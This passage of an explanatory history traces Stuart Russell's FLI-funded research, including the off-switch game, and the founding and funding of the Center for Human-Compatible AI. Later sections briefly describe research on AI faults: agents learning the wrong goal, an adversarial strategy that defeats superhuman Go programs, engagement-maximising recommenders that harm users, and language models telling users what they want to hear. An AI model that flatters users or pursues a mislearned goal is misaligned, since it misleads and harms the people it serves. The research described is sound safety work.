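Aijun Bai and Russell wrote all three papers on faster planning and learning. Their 2016 paper is about Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plans by simulating many possible futures, running most of its simulations on the promising ones. The number of possible futures grows quickly with each step. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six actions. Bai and Russell grouped very similar situations so that the program could look further ahead.

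Bai and Russell's two 2017 papers are about hierarchical reinforcement learning. A programmer writes part of the agent's behaviour as a set of small programs that call one another, and the agent learns how to make the choices left open. Sometimes one program calls another without changing anything in the outside world. Bai and Russell used these internal steps to make learning more efficient.

This research addresses the limited computing power of machines, which was part of the fourth objective, but its link to value alignment is weak. A faster planner is also better at pursuing a wrong objective, which was the concern expressed in the proposal, and FLI had not wanted projects that aimed at capability. The best argument for the research is that a useful assistant would need efficient planning to solve all but the smallest CIRL games.

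The teamwork paper, by Chang Liu and colleagues including Dragan and Griffiths, is more clearly connected to the grant. Their robot anticipated its human partner's goal and changed its own plan to fit. This improved both the team's actual performance and how well people thought it performed. Inferring someone's immediate goal is much easier than inferring their values, but the work is a practical test of the same idea and fits the second objective, which called for experiments.

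### Would the research have happened anyway?

The psychology and planning papers were arguably groundwork. To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people turn preferences into behaviour, and studying human and machine limits together was part of the proposal. Metareasoning can describe both kinds of limits in the same mathematical terms. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) presents it as a way to explain human thought and to build AI systems that are as flexible as people.

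But much of this research was already under way. Russell had worked on metareasoning since at least 1991. Lieder began researching bounded rationality with Griffiths and Noah Goodman as a master's student in Zürich, and credits two other researchers with pointing out Russell's work on the subject. In 2014, the year before the grant, Griffiths's group had presented a model of how people choose between mental strategies, and the US Office of Naval Research and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported its later development. FLI's lists show that the Berkeley team connected these papers with the grant, but not that the grant caused them. Most of the psychology and planning papers would probably have appeared without it, perhaps later or in a different form. Open Philanthropy also worried about existing research being relabelled.

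*Should Robots be Obedient?* is a better candidate for research the grant encouraged, because it follows the proposal closely. Even for this paper the evidence is thin, since the acknowledgements include thanks to a colleague for comments but no mention of a funder.

### What happened to moral metareasoning

None of the 11 papers has "moral" in its title. Kumar's list of other outputs includes an article by Russell in *Time*, "Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry", and a panel on the "moral economy of technology", but neither title suggests research on metareasoning. FLI supported research on moral decisions through other grants in the same round. Its 2016 list includes a paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues on how machines might learn moral judgement, and one by Francesca Rossi on moral preferences. The Berkeley team studied both metareasoning and value alignment, but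 apparently published little or nothing that combined them into a theory of how long a machine should think about a moral choice.

Such a theory might begin with the off-switch game. If the human is rational, the robot's gain from waiting has the same form as the value of a computation, except that the information comes from the human's decision and the delay carries no penalty. In the earlier example, waiting raised the expected result from 2 to 6. If the delay lowered the expected result by more than 4, perhaps because a pan was on fire, the robot should act at once.

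Later researchers have developed metareasoning further. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* describes a method that trains a model on its own chains of reasoning, selecting the better ones with a score based on the value of computation. By 2026, researchers were using metareasoning to help a mobile robot decide where in a radioactive area it could safely pause to plan. In both cases the designers can define both success and the downside of extra thinking. A household robot would have to estimate these from its information about the people it served, and it could misjudge how much a delay mattered to them.

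## From the grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2026

In spring 2016, about half a year into the grant, Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI". About 20 PhD students from several disciplines and 5 undergraduates took part. Kumar lists the course among the project's outputs and reports that the participants kept meeting weekly afterwards to discuss the topic. In late August, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

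The grant can't have supported many of these students. Open Philanthropy later said it would expect one graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year, so the roughly $114,000 a year recommended for Russell would have paid for fewer than two. But a course and a weekly meeting are cheap, and they brought in people whose salaries or stipends came from elsewhere.

Kumar also lists two workshops from that year. Twenty-five people met at the Hastings Center in Garrison, New York, from 24 to 26 April to discuss how to keep autonomous systems under control. They included representatives of the US Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and the engineering association IEEE. Russell co-chaired the workshop with Gary Marchant, Bart Selman and Wendell Wallach. It shares its title with a separate FLI project led by Wallach, a Yale ethicist, so Russell's grant was at most partly responsible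 for it. The second, the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, ran from 27 May to 17 June.

### The launch of CHAI

CHAI announced its launch on 29 August 2016 in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to set it up under Russell. The other founding investigators and collaborators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. By then, Russell and the other three Berkeley investigators had all co-written papers that FLI lists under the 2015 grant.

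Open Philanthropy gave four topics that the centre might study:

- learning people's values from several kinds of source, such as text and video
- objectives that depend on things a machine can only partly observe and people can only partly define, such as "health" and "death"
- the structure of human values, and the effects of people's inconsistency and limited ability to compute
- conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like, how to make trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable over time

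The interest in people's limited ability to compute comes almost directly from Russell's 2015 proposal. The interest in trade-offs between people goes beyond the grant's main models, which had one human and one robot.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of AI research and make it easier to learn about and work on. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

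### Did the grant lead to the centre?

Russell connected the grant to the centre in a statement published in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), saying that the work FLI had previously funded was already producing surprising ideas about what safe AI might look like. His slides for an FLI meeting, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, present the CIRL and off-switch research together with CHAI's aim of redirecting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The course, the weekly group and the first CIRL paper all date from the first year of the grant, and most of the centre's name came from the course.

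Open Philanthropy's launch grant was about 16 times as large as the FLI award, or nearly 10 times as large per year. Russell also had other support when Open Philanthropy made its decision: about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. The Leverhulme money came to about $150,000 a year, more than the FLI grant provided annually. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of these funds, or soon would, and that he would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result.

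Conn misleadingly names FLI and DARPA as "other funders" of the centre. Open Philanthropy described the FLI and DARPA money as existing support for Russell's own research and his students, and most of it was already committed.

Open Philanthropy had talked to Russell several times about supporting his work. Early in 2016 it made risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year, and the discussions about a centre then became more concrete. The spring course may have overlapped with these discussions, so Russell could have designed it partly with a centre in mind. Open Philanthropy had also examined Russell's plans closely during the FLI round, but the reasons it gave for funding CHAI were the needs of the field and Russell's standing in it.

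The research that CHAI inherited had several sponsors too. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges support from two sources of US defence research money, Berkeley's Deep Drive Center, CHAI and FLI. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Deep Drive Center, FLI and an NSF award. Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both, also had an NSF graduate fellowship. Neither acknowledgement gives each funder's share, so it is impossible to tell how much of either paper FLI paid for.

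The grant probably helped CHAI start with a research agenda and a group of people already working on it, but Open Philanthropy's money made the launch possible. Russell was a prominent researcher, and a much larger funder already wanted to support him, so he could probably have opened a centre without the FLI grant, though with less new research to build it on.

### Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 round

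In 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy looked back at the whole FLI round. By FLI's count, the researchers had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed the round had encouraged AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety, made safety research seem more legitimate, and opened new lines of work, but it was unsure how large these benefits were. It also thought its own contribution had added relatively little to them, because FLI would have gone ahead anyway.

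Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed to him promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. But eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. His review was also not fully independent, since he was partly assessing his own work and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

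The review mostly avoids naming projects, to protect them from unfair damage to their reputations, so it gives no verdict on the Berkeley research. Open Philanthropy did credit Russell personally with arguing for language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter on research priorities. The NSF has far more money than FLI, so this was a potentially valuable result. However, the letter came out months before Russell received his grant.

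Open Philanthropy had also become somewhat more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research to win funding, without trying to solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. This concern is relevant to much of the Berkeley team's research on planning and psychology, but not to CIRL.

### Later funding and an unresolved forecast

When Open Philanthropy made the launch grant, it forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

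Open Philanthropy did not report whether the forecast came true when it later renewed the grant. The launch money averaged about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would have needed roughly another $0.9 million a year from elsewhere to meet the forecast's spending condition in 2018. The renewal suggests that CHAI met the other condition, a good reputation.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), a record from the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the renewal to January 2021. Open Philanthropy has also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that can hire staff and buy equipment for it. The main grants were:

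| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Support for CHAI, and machine learning researchers hired by BERI |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Research and student training |
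| After November 2019 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster for CHAI |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns |

These six grants total about $20 million, more than 58 times what FLI recommended for Russell in 2015. The total excludes Open Philanthropy's earlier support for BERI, in July 2017 and January 2019.

CHAI's total budget is harder to establish. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, says that its main support comes from gifts from organisations and individuals, but gives no figure. The 2021 renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the yearly average of the launch grant. In 2016, Russell thought the centre could eventually use $7 million a year, about three times the renewal's average.

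### From one robot to many problems

By April 2022, CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and 5 staff. It was based at Berkeley and had branches at Cornell and Michigan. Its central idea was still recognisably that of the 2015 grant. Russell now contrasted this idea with what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which the machine has a fixed objective.

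Part of CHAI's research extended this idea to situations that the early games left out, such as a machine that serves many people. The economist John Harsanyi proved, roughly, that under certain conditions a group's decisions should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. CHAI researchers generalised his theorem to people who differ in their beliefs about the world as well as in what they want. They also studied people who are unsure of their own preferences, and machines from different designers that have no built-in reason to cooperate. CHAI (2020) planned, among other things, to make the new model practical, and two years later Russell still described the model as being in its first phase.

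Other research moved further from the grant. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes a simple strategy, found by CHAI researchers, that beats Go programs that normally play at a superhuman level, though no human player would fall for it. The programs failed badly in positions that their training had not prepared them for. This was not a King Midas problem, because Go's objective is completely clear and the programs had the right goal. CHAI also worked on the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, where the objective is a large part of the problem. A system that maximises the time people spend on a site may harm them by doing so.

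CHAI reported 54 papers for the 18 months to the end of 2021. This is a poor measure of its work on value alignment because the publication list also includes general machine learning research, such as a method that combines several models to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Russell was open about wanting to reach beyond a small safety community. CHAI sent most of its papers to leading mainstream AI conferences because it believed a better approach to AI would be useless if most researchers ignored it. Open Philanthropy had also hoped its funding would have this kind of influence.

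CHAI still studies when a machine should defer to a person, the question behind the off-switch game. In December 2026, its news page featured a benchmark for agents that must decide when to act alone and when to ask an expert for help, and a study of agents that learn the wrong goal in training and then face a new situation. Letting such an agent ask for help when it was uncertain mostly worked, though the researchers said their methods still had substantial weaknesses. Another project reduced language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a fault that training on human ratings can leave in place.

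CHAI's annual workshop has grown as well. Over 150 people attended the fifth, held online in June 2021. For the tenth, at Asilomar in California in June 2026, the organisers planned to invite about 250. The poster topics listed in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) include value alignment, assistance games and bounded rationality, which are all close to the original grant, but also the safety of language models, formal verification and AI governance.

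### Former members and Russell's present role

Many former students now do research at universities and AI companies. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. Rohin Shah, who wrote his doctoral thesis on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world, joined the safety team at DeepMind. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go attack, went to FAR.ai, a new company focused on AI safety. CHAI's *People* page also lists alumni at Google DeepMind, Stanford and Princeton, and lists Smitha Milli, who led the paper on robot obedience, as going to Cornell Tech.

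This is probably the best evidence that CHAI helped build the field, although it did not train all of these people from the start. Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, began their doctorates at Berkeley in 2012 and 2013, before the FLI grant or the centre existed. Fisac still works on assistance games and co-wrote *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

Besides its own doctoral students, CHAI usually trains around seven interns a year, including some from technical jobs who want to move into AI safety, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

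Russell still led CHAI in 2026. His university profile that March listed him as a Distinguished Professor and the centre's director, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell — Role / Title*. Another Longterm Wiki page names Mark Nitzberg as executive director and Sarah Otis as assistant director. Russell also directs Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and spends much of his time on public debate and policy. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, and CHAI has advised on draft AI rules in the European Union and the United States.

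In an October 2026 interview with The Information, Russell said he regretted the term "alignment", which he had first used in 2014. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported the interview in Ukrainian. Russell said the word makes people think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He was changing his vocabulary more than his method, since CIRL does not require the machine to be certain of what people want. He also criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He would rather have governments require companies to certify their models as safe before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.
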